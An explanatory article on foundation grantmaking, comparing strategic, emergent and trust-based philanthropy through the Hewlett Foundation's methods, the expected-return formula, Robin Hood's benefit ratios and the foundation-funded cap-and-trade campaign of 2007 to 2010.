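# Strategic philanthropy versus trust-based and emergent grantmaking

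## How foundations make grants, and what is in dispute

Strategic philanthropy, emergent grantmaking and trust-based philanthropy are three ways for a charitable foundation to give away its money. A strategic funder sets clear goals, pays for an evidence-based plan to reach them and monitors progress. An emergent funder has a broad aim but no fixed plan. A trust-based funder leaves most decisions to the organisations it supports. Foundations and their advisers have argued over these approaches since the late 1990s, in fields such as climate policy, schooling and, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence. Much of the argument is about ordinary features of a grant, such as how long it lasts and what the recipient may spend it on.

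### Foundations and program officers

A grantmaking foundation holds private wealth for charitable purposes and gives some of it away each year. According to the US Internal Revenue Service, a private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually a family or corporation, and most make grants instead of running charitable work themselves. Their grantees are mostly public charities, such as universities, hospitals and nonprofit groups that raise money from many donors. American foundations gave $117.15 billion in 2025, nearly a fifth of all US charitable giving, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026).

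US law requires fairly little of foundations. As the political theorist Rob Reich explained in Boston Review, a foundation must pay out at least five percent of its assets a year, a sum that can include its own running costs, and file a tax form with basic facts about its trustees, staff and assets. It does not have to publish a strategy or evaluate its grants.

A large foundation may have a small staff for the money it handles. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in California, whose presidents have written at length about how to make grants, had assets of about $13.9 billion at the end of 2024. According to its *About Us* page, about 130 employees manage some 3,000 active grants.

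Grantees deal with a program officer, who finds, assesses and oversees grants in one field. The Johnson Center's *Program Officer Competency Model* (2021) divides the job into relationships and field-building; proposals and due diligence; and strategy, evaluation and learning. *Benchmarking Program Officer Roles and Responsibilities* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 150 program officers at American foundations that give at least $5 million a year. About half had 40 or more grants open at once. Of those surveyed, 62 percent listed internal administration among the biggest demands on their time, and only 36 percent listed relationships.

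Program officers seldom make the final decision on a grant, but they have a lot of influence over it. In the same survey, 90 percent said their foundation's leaders accept their funding recommendations often or very often.

### From first contact to renewal

In responsive grantmaking, the funder chooses among proposals that others bring, while in active grantmaking it identifies a gap and finds or creates an organisation to fill it. Many foundations do both. According to *For Interested Grantseekers*, the Heising-Simons Foundation accepts open applications for scientific workshops and conferences, but takes other letters of inquiry (short first outlines) and full proposals by invitation. Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, describes Hewlett as mostly proactive and advises newcomers to find someone who can introduce them.

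At its most active, a funder chooses a goal and funds different organisations to do parts of the work. Paul Brest's *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents* (2015) describes how the Hewlett Foundation, where he had been president, set out to cut pollution from heavy construction equipment. No single organisation had that as a major goal or could do the whole job, so the foundation funded separate groups with expertise in technology, health and federal regulation. Together they persuaded industry and the Environmental Protection Agency to act.

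Once a proposal looks promising, the foundation does due diligence, checking that the organisation is sound and can lawfully receive the money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026) describes checks using public records, conversations and short written questions, often before any decision on the grant. Some foundations also visit the organisation. If MacArthur finds a problem, it may add reporting requirements, attach conditions to payments or delay the money.

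The program officer then makes a recommendation, and the foundation's leaders or board approve or reject it. A successful applicant signs an agreement and begins reporting to the foundation. At the Erb Family Foundation, a new grantee reports after six months and again two months after the grant ends, and has to describe any disappointments and its efforts to find further funding. Holders of multi-year grants report annually, ten weeks before the board reviews the next instalment.

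When a grant comes up for renewal, the foundation either deepens its relationship with the grantee or ends it. Larry Kramer, who succeeded Brest at Hewlett, compared the early years of a strategy to a courtship in his 2014 *Letter from President Larry Kramer*. The foundation starts with many small, short grants for particular projects, watches how the recipients perform, and gives the best of them larger and longer grants with fewer restrictions.

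### What the money may pay for, and for how long

A grantee must spend a project grant, also called a restricted grant, on an activity agreed with the funder. It can spend an unrestricted grant, also called general operating support, on anything within its mission, including rent, salaries and work it hadn't originally planned.

Brest described a continuum between the two in the Hewlett Foundation's annual report for 2002. At one end, the donor makes an unrestricted gift, as an alumnus might to a university. Next is what Brest called negotiated general operating support, in which the funder and grantee agree on a strategic plan, its outcomes and how they will assess progress, and the money supports the whole organisation. Further along, the grantee designs a project and takes it to funders, as professors do with research. At the far end, the funder designs the project and looks for someone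 to carry it out.

Grantees mostly prefer grants with fewer restrictions, partly for financial reasons. Project grants often pay only a fraction of overheads such as electricity and bookkeeping, so funders who pay only for projects rely on others to cover the rest. Brest estimates that an organisation may need from 25 cents to more than a dollar of other money to support each dollar of project funding.

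American tax law gives advocacy groups another reason to prefer unrestricted grants. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but a charity may later use an unrestricted grant to lobby without putting the foundation in breach, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. A project grant may not exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*. If a campaign will cost $200,000 this year and $50,000 of that is for lobbying, one foundation can give it at most $150,000.

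A grant's length is a separate matter from its restrictions, and accounting rules can discourage long grants. In Kramer's example, a grantee is to receive $300,000 over three years. Three annual grants of $100,000 provide the same money as one three-year grant, but with more administration. Hewlett, however, charged the full amount of a grant to the year it was made, so the three-year grant used three times as much of the program officer's current budget. When the 2008 crash forced cuts of 40 percent over two years, staff shortened many grants to preserve their annual size, and those grantees remained on yearly renewals. In 2014 the board approved $21 million to move perhaps 150 to 200 grants back to three years. Long grants also leave less money for new grantees, because more of it is already promised to existing ones.

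### Four decisions

People who argue about strategic philanthropy often speak of control as a single thing, which a funder keeps or gives up. A grant involves at least four decisions:

1. who sets the goal, meaning the change that the money is supposed to bring about;
2. who chooses the means of reaching it;
3. how tightly the funder ties the money;
4. who judges success, and by what measure.

An invented charity, the Alder River Trust, exists to reduce fertiliser runoff into one river. A foundation has the same narrow goal, which it chose without consulting anyone. The foundation can still give the trust an unrestricted three-year grant, because nearly anything the trust does will serve that goal. The trust might hire a lawyer, repair its roof or pay farmers to plant hedges.

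Suppose that the foundation also wants help from a national group that works on forests, fisheries and air quality as well as rivers. Some of an unrestricted grant would go to the group's other work, so the foundation offers a project grant for work on the river. The foundation's goal is as narrow as before, but it restricts this grant because the goal overlaps less with the group's work. *The Reverse Site Visit* (Loh, 2019) describes a day and a half spent shadowing a Hewlett program officer who reasoned in much the same way. The officer favoured general support where a grantee's mission largely matched the foundation's and thought project support might suit a group with only one relevant programme.

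Narrow goals make unrestricted grants harder to place. Brest contrasts a donor who wants to protect the environment, and can make unrestricted grants to any number of groups, with one who wants to protect the greater sage-grouse and will find few organisations devoted to the bird. The second donor can still make unrestricted grants to those few.

Project grants can differ in who chooses the means. The national group's staff might have designed the river work themselves, or the foundation might have drawn up the plan and hired them to follow it. To judge success, the foundation could accept the Alder River Trust's own account of its progress or insist on nitrate readings at a particular bridge. This last choice can reverse the others, because even a trust with wholly unrestricted money has a good reason to spend it just upstream of the bridge if renewal depends on the readings there.

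The Hewlett Foundation's record is decent evidence that strategy and flexible funding can go together. From 2001 through at least 2014, its presidents were among the best-known defenders of strategic philanthropy. In 2001 general operating support made up only 11 percent of the grant budgets of large American foundations, but at about the same time it made up almost half of Hewlett's grant dollars. In 2014 Kramer put Hewlett's typical share at 65 to 70 percent, counting unrestricted money for a single programme within a larger organisation. For 2024 the foundation reports that nearly three-fourths of its funding was flexible.

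Of the four decisions, strategic funders are firmest about choosing the goal themselves. Brest states explicitly that strategy begins only after the donor has picked a goal and offers no guidance on which goals are worth having. The means must follow a plan based on evidence, which the funder, the grantee or both may write. Brest favours general support by default when the funder's and grantee's goals are reasonably well aligned. Both monitor progress, preferably with measures they have agreed on, and the funder weighs a grant's possible benefit and chance of success against its cost.

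Emergent funders also start with an aim of their own, but a broad one. They expect the means, and even the specific outcomes, to emerge as events unfold, because a detailed plan for a complex problem goes out of date almost at once. The approach doesn't specify who should do the adapting, so a funder could keep that role for itself. It also has no fixed rule about restricting grants, although money tied to one activity is awkward to move when circumstances change. Success is harder to define without a final target set in advance, so funders and grantees have to judge it by what they learn as they go.

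Trust-based funders give up the most control. They offer unrestricted money for several years, ask for little paperwork, and defer to the grantee on means and, to a large extent, on what counts as success. The grantee also sets its own goals within its mission. But the funder keeps the large power of deciding whom to trust. A foundation that funds only river charities, for example, has already chosen the cause, however much it defers to them afterwards.

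### Why grantees seldom refuse or complain

A charity that dislikes a funder's plan can in principle turn the money down, but Brest concedes that many organisations live on a patchwork of project grants that pull them away from their mission. The funder's power over them comes from deciding whether to renew a grant. Brest's statement in the Hewlett Foundation's 2002 report treats accountability as weak where the funder's only control is the grantee's hope of another grant. For a charity with salaries to pay, however, that hope gives the funder strong control, even if nobody at the foundation makes a threat.

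Recipients sometimes refuse donations. In 2016 Bill Gates offered to donate 100,000 hens in developing countries, and Bolivia's government rejected the offer as offensive. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that surveys foundations and their grantees, contrasts this with nonprofits, which usually keep quiet for fear of alienating funders.

Foundations face little other outside pressure. Reich argues in Boston Review that a company with bad products loses customers and a politician with bad policies loses votes, but a foundation that makes bad grants has neither customers nor voters to lose. Grantees could criticize foundations but have little incentive to do so. Reich does not want to abolish foundations, because the same freedom lets them pay for unpopular causes and for experiments too slow for a company or a government.

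*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, objects that this idea of accountability is too formal. Federal judges face no voters either, it argues, yet public opinion influences them informally. That seems fair about a foundation's general conduct, but informal influence is not much help to a single charity waiting to hear about next year's grant.

Funders may not notice when grantees hold back. In the survey by Buteau and colleagues, 88 percent of program officers believed that their grantees felt comfortable approaching them with a problem. But Nonprofit Quarterly's *Are Nonprofits Ready to Give Foundations Direct Feedback* (2015) concludes that nonprofits will be honest with funders when they are anonymous and mostly not otherwise. The gap persisted in a September 2025 survey, reported in Candid's *Do foundation leaders know what nonprofits need now*. Over 90 percent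 of foundation leaders rated their own foundations effective at understanding and responding to grantees' challenges, and nonprofits agreed less often. In *The View From the Other Side*, MacIntosh (2026) points to research on unequal relationships in general, which finds that the weaker partner has to watch the stronger one closely for its own safety, while the stronger doesn't need to do the same.

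Candid feedback also does little good unless the funder wants it. Buchanan once told a donor and his staff that their foundation pressured grantees to change their priorities far more than other foundations did, and that grantees did not find it approachable when problems arose. The donor and staff were pleased, and one staff member said a strained relationship was a sign they were doing something right.

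## Strategic philanthropy takes shape, 1999 to 2008

In late 1999 the Harvard Business Review published *Philanthropy's New Agenda*, by Michael Porter, a Harvard professor of business strategy, and Mark Kramer, who ran an investment firm and had just helped to found the Center for Effective Philanthropy. (He is not the Larry Kramer who later led Hewlett.) Porter and Kramer (1999) argued that American foundations were satisfied with doing good and made little effort to find out how much good they did.

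Porter and Kramer began their case with tax. When a donor gives $100 to a charity, the government loses about $40 in revenue and the charity has $100 to spend. When the donor gives $100 to a foundation, the government loses the same $40, but the foundation pays out only about $5.50 a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the first five years of grants are worth $21 today and the first hundred years $55. These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5.5 percent, the same payments continued forever would be worth the full $100. Whatever the rate, the public pays up front for benefits that come later, and Porter and Kramer concluded that foundations owe the public more than donors could have achieved by giving directly.

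They ranked four ways a foundation could do this, from least to most valuable: choosing better grantees than other donors would, attracting other donors to those grantees, helping grantees perform better, and paying for knowledge that changes a whole field. Their examples of the last included crop research by the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, which produced strains of wheat and rice that doubled and tripled yields.

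Few foundations worked like this. The average foundation made grants in ten unrelated fields each year, and 95 percent of all foundation grants lasted one year. Foundations spent almost nothing on evaluation, and their staff had little reason to want it, since they could be blamed if a programme failed but weren't rewarded if it succeeded.

Porter and Kramer took their remedy from business. A foundation should choose a narrow position, fit all its activities to it, and turn down other good causes. They admired the Philanthropic Ventures Foundation in Oakland, California, which paid for classroom materials. Teachers faxed in a request, with no application form, and got an answer within an hour and a check within a day. Yet in *The Power of Theories of Change*, Brest (2010) described Bill Somerville, who was running the foundation by then, as a "radical skeptic" who trusted his own intuition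 over plans and evaluations. In 1999, then, a foundation could count as strategic because it was focused, even without a written account of how its grants would lead to results. The Hewlett Foundation made that written account central.

### Brest, Harvey and a definition

Paul Brest, a former dean of Stanford Law School, became Hewlett's president in 2000, and Hal Harvey directed its environment program. They wrote *Money Well Spent* (2008), the fullest statement of strategic philanthropy. By the time it was published, Harvey had left Hewlett to run the ClimateWorks Foundation. He later said publicly that he regretted promoting the approach.

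Harvey was enthusiastic about strategic philanthropy in 2004. *Philanthropy Class* (2004), a blogger's notes on a talk he gave at Stanford, records his advice to begin by asking who will make a decision, whom they listen to and what rules bind them. American energy spending was then about $600 billion a year, roughly 10,000 times what philanthropy spent on the subject, so Harvey's team concentrated on the state commissions that regulate electricity companies. He said that in some cases $1 million spent on legal briefs influenced $2 billion of new projects, and that across 15 states the return was 1,000 to 1. Harvey was describing his own programme, and influencing a project is a weaker claim than causing it, but the example shows why the approach appealed to people trying to solve large problems with small budgets.

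Other organisations helped to spread these ideas. HistPhil (2020), a site on the history of philanthropy, lists the consulting firms Bridgespan and FSG, half a dozen university research centres and two journals among the newcomers of the period. *A Decade of Outcome-Oriented Philanthropy* (2012) credits Brest with doing more than anyone else for the cause. It is a notice for a debate at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank where one of his main critics was based.

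Brest treats "strategic", "outcome-oriented" and "effective" philanthropy as the same thing. Its three parts are clear goals, evidence-based strategies, and monitoring that lets both funder and grantee correct course.

Brest leaves the choice of goal to the donor, so the definition covers cultural opportunities for the well-to-do as well as the basic needs of the world's poorest people. He also does not rank attacking a problem's causes above relieving its symptoms. Handing out bed nets can be as strategic as developing a malaria vaccine if the evidence and planning are sound.

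A blogger's review, Philanthropica's *Money Well Spent?* (2008), called this neutrality about goals a serious weakness, because a donor who wants the most impact must first ask what sort of impact to seek. Neutrality lets Brest and Harvey advise any donor, but the objection is a good one because their method serves a trivial goal as efficiently as an important one and gives the people affected no say in the choice of goal.

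### From goal to course correction

*Money Well Spent* explains its method partly through an invented charity, the Northside Neighborhood Center. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute attacked the story in a speech at the Hewlett Foundation. In his retelling, the center asks a community foundation for more money because its largely Latino clients need more food and other necessities each winter, which the center blames on seasonal unemployment. The foundation doubts this and asks for a survey of clients. The survey points to illness, and the public health commissioner suggests influenza.

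The goal is now to prevent the winter rise in need. A theory of change explains how an activity will lead to the intended result. In this case, the theory is that vaccinated breadwinners will miss less work and their families will need less help. Brest wants evidence for such a theory, either from understanding the mechanism or from observing what happened elsewhere.

The logic model comes next and sets out the theory as a chain from money and activities to outputs and outcomes. The money pays for vaccine and Spanish-speaking outreach workers. They contact 75 percent of 3,000 residents, 80 percent of those sign up, 60 percent of those appear for the injection, and the vaccine works for 90 percent, which leaves 972 people protected. Of these, 146 workers keep a total of $70,080 in wages. They make up 15 percent of the 972, presumably the share who would otherwise have caught flu. The programme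 would cost $73,700, slightly more than it saves, so the foundation and the center look for alternatives.

The injections are outputs, and the wages and the reduced need for food are outcomes. Harvey complained in his Stanford talk that most grant applicants promised outputs, such as workshops, without defining success. The chain also helps to find a weak assumption. If 65 percent of those who signed up came, instead of 60, the wages saved would exceed the programme's original cost, though some of the gain would be spent on extra vaccine. A small trial could test the attendance rate before anyone spent $73,700.

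Schambra thought the exercise insulted people who knew their neighborhood. He wanted the foundation to visit, see whether the parking lot was full and whether local people respected the center, and then write the check. A full parking lot is good evidence of demand, but it can't show whether another service would reduce the need. His complaint about the burden on charities is harder to answer, because a charity that applies to twelve foundations might have to satisfy twelve different ideas of an acceptable theory of change.

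Once a plan is agreed, its milestones come from the logic model. The Hewlett Foundation's *Doing good today and better tomorrow* (2009) distinguishes a metric, such as the number of acres under strict protection, from a target, such as 100,000 more acres in five years. The foundation's environment staff tied their budget for conservation in the North American West to such targets so that they could move money if one part of the plan fell behind.

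Harvey also gave an example of the last step, course correction. An energy fund had persuaded companies including IBM, BP and Shell to set targets for cutting their carbon emissions, and about one more company was joining each month. After George W. Bush was elected in 2000, companies no longer feared government action. None joined for six months, so the fund turned to the states instead.

Hewlett was weak on the third part of Brest's definition for much of the period in which it was becoming the model of strategic philanthropy. As he prepared to leave, Brest (2012) wrote that the foundation at first "mouthed the concepts" and asked grantees to do the same. It had begun systematic monitoring and evaluation only in the previous several years.

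### The expected-return formula

A foundation will usually find more plausible plans than it can afford. In 2007 Hewlett's Global Development Program began to compare them by expected return, with help from a consulting firm, Redstone Strategy Group. Tuan (2008), in *Profiles of Eight Integrated Cost Approaches*, prepared for the Gates Foundation, gives the formula:

Expected return = (benefit in a perfect world × likelihood of success × the philanthropy's contribution) ÷ cost

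The first term is the benefit if everything goes to plan. The third is the share of the result that the foundation can credit to its own money and influence, since other funders are usually involved. The cost includes the foundation's overheads.

Hewlett applied the formula to a $30 million, eight-year programme against corruption in Nigeria, which would pay groups to track public spending and monitor budgets. According to *Calculated Impact*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article that Brest, Harvey and Kelvin Low adapted from the book, staff estimated that this work, across all funders, could double the incomes of 8 million people living on less than $2 a day. They put the chance of success at 25 percent. Hewlett would supply less than 5 percent of the total effort, but staff gave it 10 percent of the credit because they expected its involvement to be catalytic. Multiplying 8 million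 by the 25 percent chance of success and Hewlett's 10 percent credit gives 200,000 people, or about 6,700 for each $1 million. Staff valued a doubled income at $6,440 per person over ten years, so each dollar would produce about $43 in benefits.

If the staff had claimed credit only in proportion to Hewlett's spending, they would have cut that figure by at least half. That might not have mattered in this case, because the programme scored about 400 on a wider index that also counted other improvements in wellbeing, and Hewlett looked further at anything that scored at least 150.

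A hypothetical case shows what happens when the margin is small. A foundation is considering a $10 million campaign for a law that would bring $1 billion in benefits. It expects to deserve 20 percent of the credit if the law passes.

| Chance of success | Benefit credited to the foundation | Expected return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 million | 0.4 |
| 5% | $10 million | 1.0 |
| 10% | $20 million | 2.0 |

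At 5 percent, the campaign repays its cost. At 2 percent it returns 40 cents for every dollar spent, and at 10 percent it returns $2. If nobody can tell 2 percent from 10, the formula can't determine whether to fund the campaign, and whoever supplies the percentage in effect makes the decision. If the foundation's share of the credit is also uncertain, and could be anything from 10 to 30 percent, the expected return could be anything from 20 cents to $3 for every dollar spent.

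Brest accepts that advocacy's chances of success are usually this hard to estimate. In a 2012 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he compares a campaign for renewable electricity with a hypothetical programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. Researchers can test the pregnancy programme on thousands of girls and find, say, that 4 percent of participants become pregnant, compared with 7 percent of non-participants. A funder then knows roughly what results to expect for its money. Nobody can run such a trial on a campaign to persuade a particular commission at a particular time. Brest writes that even experts are overconfident when they estimate the chances of unlikely events.

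The foundation could correct its estimate only very slowly from experience. Suppose it ran twenty separate campaigns with the same odds. All twenty would fail about two times in three if the chance of success were 2 percent, and about one time in eight if it were 10 percent. Twenty failures in a row would therefore be only moderate evidence for the lower figure, and no foundation is likely to run twenty campaigns so alike.

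The formula is more useful for finding a threshold. The invented campaign is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 5 percent, and whether it is above 5 percent is a clearer question to put to people who know the legislature. If the benefit were $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent, and the foundation could go ahead without deciding whether the chance was 2 percent or 10. Brest defends expected return in a similar way. He calls it a "mindset" that requires no calculation and says it can still help a donor judge whether an attempt is worthwhile. But when the possible benefit is enormous, nearly every campaign passes, including poorly designed ones, so the threshold would give a funder working on climate change little help in choosing among them.

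Brest, Harvey and Low offer a second defence in *Calculated Impact*. They argue that even an estimate with a huge margin of error is the funder's best guess, and that the funder has no reason in advance to think it too high or too low. That may be true of a single estimate, but Hewlett applied the formula to more than 100 kinds of investment. A foundation that ranks many rough estimates and picks from the top will tend to pick programmes it has overestimated, so it should expect them to do worse than their scores.

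Hewlett's staff knew about many of these problems and tried to reduce them. For the Western conservation plan, they surveyed specialists about the benefits, odds and costs of particular policies, and had a second group with wider knowledge discuss and rank the results. The experts moved fuel standards and energy efficiency down the list because national climate campaigns already covered them. Staff also tested whether changing some assumptions would change the choice of strategies, and the core of the plan stayed fairly stable. However, the assumptions the Hewlett Foundation names concern damage to land and the future climate, and political odds are harder to estimate. Tuan lists both the likelihood of success and the philanthropy's contribution as subjective measures.

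Foundations still use calculations of this kind. Program staff at Open Philanthropy (2025), a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, use rough estimates of social return to compare grants. According to Coefficient Giving, these estimates usually combine the benefits per year, the number of years, the chance of success and the cost.

### The foundation as general contractor

The formula helps a foundation choose a plan, but sometimes no single grantee can carry it out. In Hewlett's campaign against pollution from construction equipment, each grantee did part of the work while the foundation oversaw the whole plan. Brest compares the foundation's role to that of an architect or general contractor, who hires carpenters, electricians and plumbers and coordinates their work.

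Brest generally wants funders to treat grantees as partners in making strategy, but he says the word fits less well when a funder is in effect buying a service. He also thinks only a foundation with expert staff can do such work, which "often verges on the operational".

Brest counts the campaign as a success, but he was president of the foundation that designed it. He gives no figures for the grants or the pollution avoided, and he doesn't say what the Environmental Protection Agency would have done without the campaign. The case is better evidence that a foundation can assemble a coalition for a job nobody else has taken on than of the return on the grants.

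Critics worried about what would happen if many foundations worked this way. Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation, said that half of the results she was proudest of there came from ideas that others had brought in because they needed money. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Notes on the Limitations of Strategic Philanthropy*, she feared that funders who designed everything themselves would lose such ideas. The Hewlett Foundation's 2009 paper acknowledges a similar danger, that grantees could end up merely carrying out other people's decisions. It recommends that the funder plan the strategy when the goal is larger than any one organisation's work, and leave more of the planning to grantees when one of them, or a group, already covers the whole problem. By that rule, the construction-equipment campaign was a reasonable exception. But the rule protects grantees less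 than it seems to, because the foundation chooses the goal and can choose one that no existing organisation covers.

### Numbers against judgment

In the 2004 essay collection *Just Money*, two former foundation presidents, Bruce Sievers and Dennis Collins, objected to the new enthusiasm for measurement. Sievers feared that a focus on measurable outcomes would distort a charity's work or hide more important aims that nobody could measure. Philanthropy had helped build the environmental, conservative and gay equality movements, and he did not think anyone could have justified that support by its return on investment. Collins thought that funders who wanted quick, countable results would avoid large, messy problems.

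The Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York City, went further than most funders in quantifying the benefits of its grants. It estimates, in dollars, how much a programme raises the lifetime income or living standards of poor people, multiplies that by the share it credits to its own grant, and divides by the size of the grant. This lets it compare grants to different kinds of programmes, such as a school and a clinic.

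Robin Hood explains the method with a fictional training scheme called Bob's Jobs, based on real programmes. Of 150 women who enrol, 72 finish and become construction workers. Forty-one of them keep their jobs only a few months and together gain $120,000. The other 31 are still employed after a year and earn about $12,000 a year more than before. Robin Hood assumes that they will work for 30 years and that their children will also earn more, which brings the total benefit to about $9.2 million. It takes credit for half and divides that $4.6 million by its grant of $200,000, which gives a benefit of $23 for each dollar, compared with $12 for a health clinic and $1.90 for a programme that helps people manage their money.

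Nearly all of that $23 comes from 31 women and a guess that their jobs will last thirty years. If the jobs lasted ten years, with the other assumptions unchanged, the figure would fall to roughly $10 and Bob's Jobs would rank below the clinic. Robin Hood's share of the credit is also a judgment. Its grant covered 57 percent of the scheme's budget, but its staff lowered the share to 50 percent because they thought the charity could replace some of the money if the foundation withdrew.

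Michael Weinstein, the foundation's chief program officer, denied that the ratios settled decisions. He compared a funder who relied on them alone to a college that admitted students solely on their test scores. A less comfortable member of his staff said that a seven-to-one ratio "sticks in the mind", however many papers are written about its flaws. Tuan gives some support to that worry, reporting that Robin Hood's board saw the ratios with every proposal and was "very compelled" by the idea of applying investment principles to giving.

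In reply, Brest admits that Hewlett sometimes gave numerical estimates more weight than they deserved, until program officers objected to figures that did not fit their experience. But he considers relying on intuition alone at least as dangerous as relying on data alone, and he recommends that staff check their judgment and the numbers against each other. Hewlett's Performing Arts Program, for example, tracked attendance and the mix of people in the audience, but it also relied on site visits, interviews and reviews of finances.

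He also argues that Sievers conflates two kinds of work. Logic models and metrics suit a charity that provides a service, but funders of large social movements have to adapt them. The distinction is fair, but it means the numbers are less trustworthy for the ambitious campaigns that Brest most wanted foundations to attempt than for programmes like Bob's Jobs.

He is more persuasive against Collins. A large enough benefit can justify a small chance of success, so judging grants by expected return doesn't favour safe projects. Hewlett acted on that reasoning. By its own account in Alliance magazine, it spent more than a quarter of its annual grants budget on advocacy for policies against global warming, though it thought success fairly unlikely.

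Most donors did not make such calculations. Brest cited a survey in which 21 percent of donors asked about a charity's performance and only 3 percent used the answer to choose between charities. In a HistPhil (2018) forum on the book's second edition, a decade after the first, one contributor still found that only a small minority of donors followed norms of effectiveness.

Brest agreed with those who hesitated that strategic philanthropy should meet its own standard of evidence, and that its supporters should be able to show that it does more good than giving from passion or habit. But he could not fully answer their argument. Donors have such different goals, he wrote, that an experiment to test whether it does would be very hard to design. The case for the approach ultimately rested on a belief that deliberate and systematic effort makes success more likely.

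## Two large tests: climate law and teacher evaluation, 2007 to 2018

Nobody has run the experiment that Brest thought too hard to design, but between 2007 and 2018 American funders tried strategic philanthropy on a very large scale in two fields, climate policy and schools. In both fields they chose the goal and much of how to pursue it, and they missed the main result they wanted.

### A plan to cut 30 billion tons

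In 2007 six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, sponsored a study of what philanthropy should do about global warming. Harvey, then still at Hewlett, sat on the steering committee. Consultants sought the views of more than 150 experts for the resulting report, California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). *Design to Win* set a goal of cutting the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions by 30 billion tons by 2030, about half of what the consultants expected the world to emit that year.

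The consultants estimated that existing technology could achieve about 25 of the 30 billion tons. To decide where foundations should help, they looked first for choices that would commit a country to decades of pollution, such as building a coal plant. They also compared costs per ton and focused mostly on the United States, the European Union, China and India. Their final list covered about 11 billion tons. Foundations were spending about $200 million a year on climate, and the consultants thought the work on the list would require another $600 million a year.

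A federal limit on American emissions was one of the top priorities. The consultants wanted foundations to pay for model policies and analyses of bills, educate voters and legislators, and build broad coalitions. They were especially worried about a badly designed law, which could lock in high emissions for years. They seemed sure that some law would come, and wrote that a price on carbon in America and Europe was a question of "when" and "how" and no longer of "if".

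In 2008 Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation set up the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan, with Harvey as chief executive. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*, Hewlett committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, and the three foundations together committed more than $1.1 billion. Harvey told the New York Times that ClimateWorks had "the best data in the world" on how to prevent climate change.

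Inside Philanthropy's *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) describes how ClimateWorks used the data to divide the world into a grid of six regions and five economic sectors, which staff called the "Sudoku", and estimate the possible carbon savings in each square. The consulting firm McKinsey helped with the work and earned nearly $45 million from it. The grid could be used to estimate how much carbon a law would save if it passed, but not whether it would get the sixty votes it needed in the US Senate.

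### The bargain with industry

The funders and their grantees wanted a cap-and-trade law. Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions and lowers the limit over time. Companies need permits for what they emit, and a company that can cut its emissions cheaply may sell its spare permits to one that can't.

The foundations did a good deal to make this idea the common policy, though they did not invent it. The Environmental Defense Fund, a large advocacy group, had helped draft a 1990 law that used it against the sulphur dioxide in acid rain. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), a history of the climate campaign, reports that this pollution fell by 64 percent at a fraction of the expected cost. In 2002 Hewlett founded a bipartisan energy commission, which two years later recommended a cap for the whole economy. Hewlett, Packard, ClimateWorks and two other Californian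 funders then invested heavily in the campaign.

The Environmental Defense Fund and other national groups negotiated the details with large companies in a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including electric utilities, oil refiners and carmakers. The companies expected a law soon and wanted to help write it. Every decision needed consensus, and one participant recalled "literally thousands of hours" in the meeting room. In January 2009 the coalition published a blueprint in which it proposed cutting emissions by up to 80 percent from their 2005 level by 2050 and giving companies many free permits at first.

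The bargain was uneven. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol points out that a company could win favourable terms inside the coalition while its trade association lobbied against the whole law. She explains that the environmental groups had no such second option, so they kept giving ground.

The grants followed the same strategy. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, reports that the funders who backed or followed the 2007 plan gave more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011. Over half of it went to 25 organisations, nearly all of them professional national groups that specialised in law, policy analysis and negotiation. Very few grants paid for grassroots organising. Bartosiewicz and Miley concluded that the funders, by pooling their money and coordinating their plans, drew advocacy groups to a "preordained mission"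 instead of trusting them to find their own solutions.

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, many from places that depended on coal or oil, and the bill needed the votes of eight Republicans to pass. That summer the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings across the country. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In the Senate, where the bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, successive attempts at compromise failed. By July 2010 no Republican senator supported any version, and the Democratic leader gave up without holding a floor vote.

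The international half of the plan had also gone badly. ClimateWorks had invested heavily in the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, which ended without the binding agreement the funders wanted.

### Theory, execution or luck

A plan can fail because its theory of change was wrong, because people carried it out badly, or because events went against it. A funder should drop a wrong theory, but a sound plan that was poorly executed needs better management, and one that met with bad luck may deserve a second try.

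Skocpol blamed the funders' and environmental groups' theory that an agreement among experts and business leaders would bring votes from both parties, with only general approval needed from the public. She compared their campaign with the one for health reform, which passed in March 2010 under the same president, in the same recession and against the same protesters. Health reformers had studied their defeat of 1993 and 1994, while climate reformers were trying to repeat their success of 1990.

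The health campaign also had Health Care for America Now, a national coalition of unions, community groups and consumer groups with local branches. To join its steering committee, an organisation had to supply two staff members and at least $500,000 in money or other resources. In January 2010 a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts, and health reform lost its 60th vote in the Senate. Local groups in the coalition pressed nervous House Democrats to pass the reform anyway, but nobody did the same for the climate bill.

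The climate campaign spent money on public outreach. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year. Clean Energy Works, which started only after the House had voted, spent about $50 million on advertising and sent about 200 organisers to 28 states. Its slogan was "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security", which explained little about the bill. In a national poll in May 2009, only 24 percent of people said they understood what cap and trade meant.

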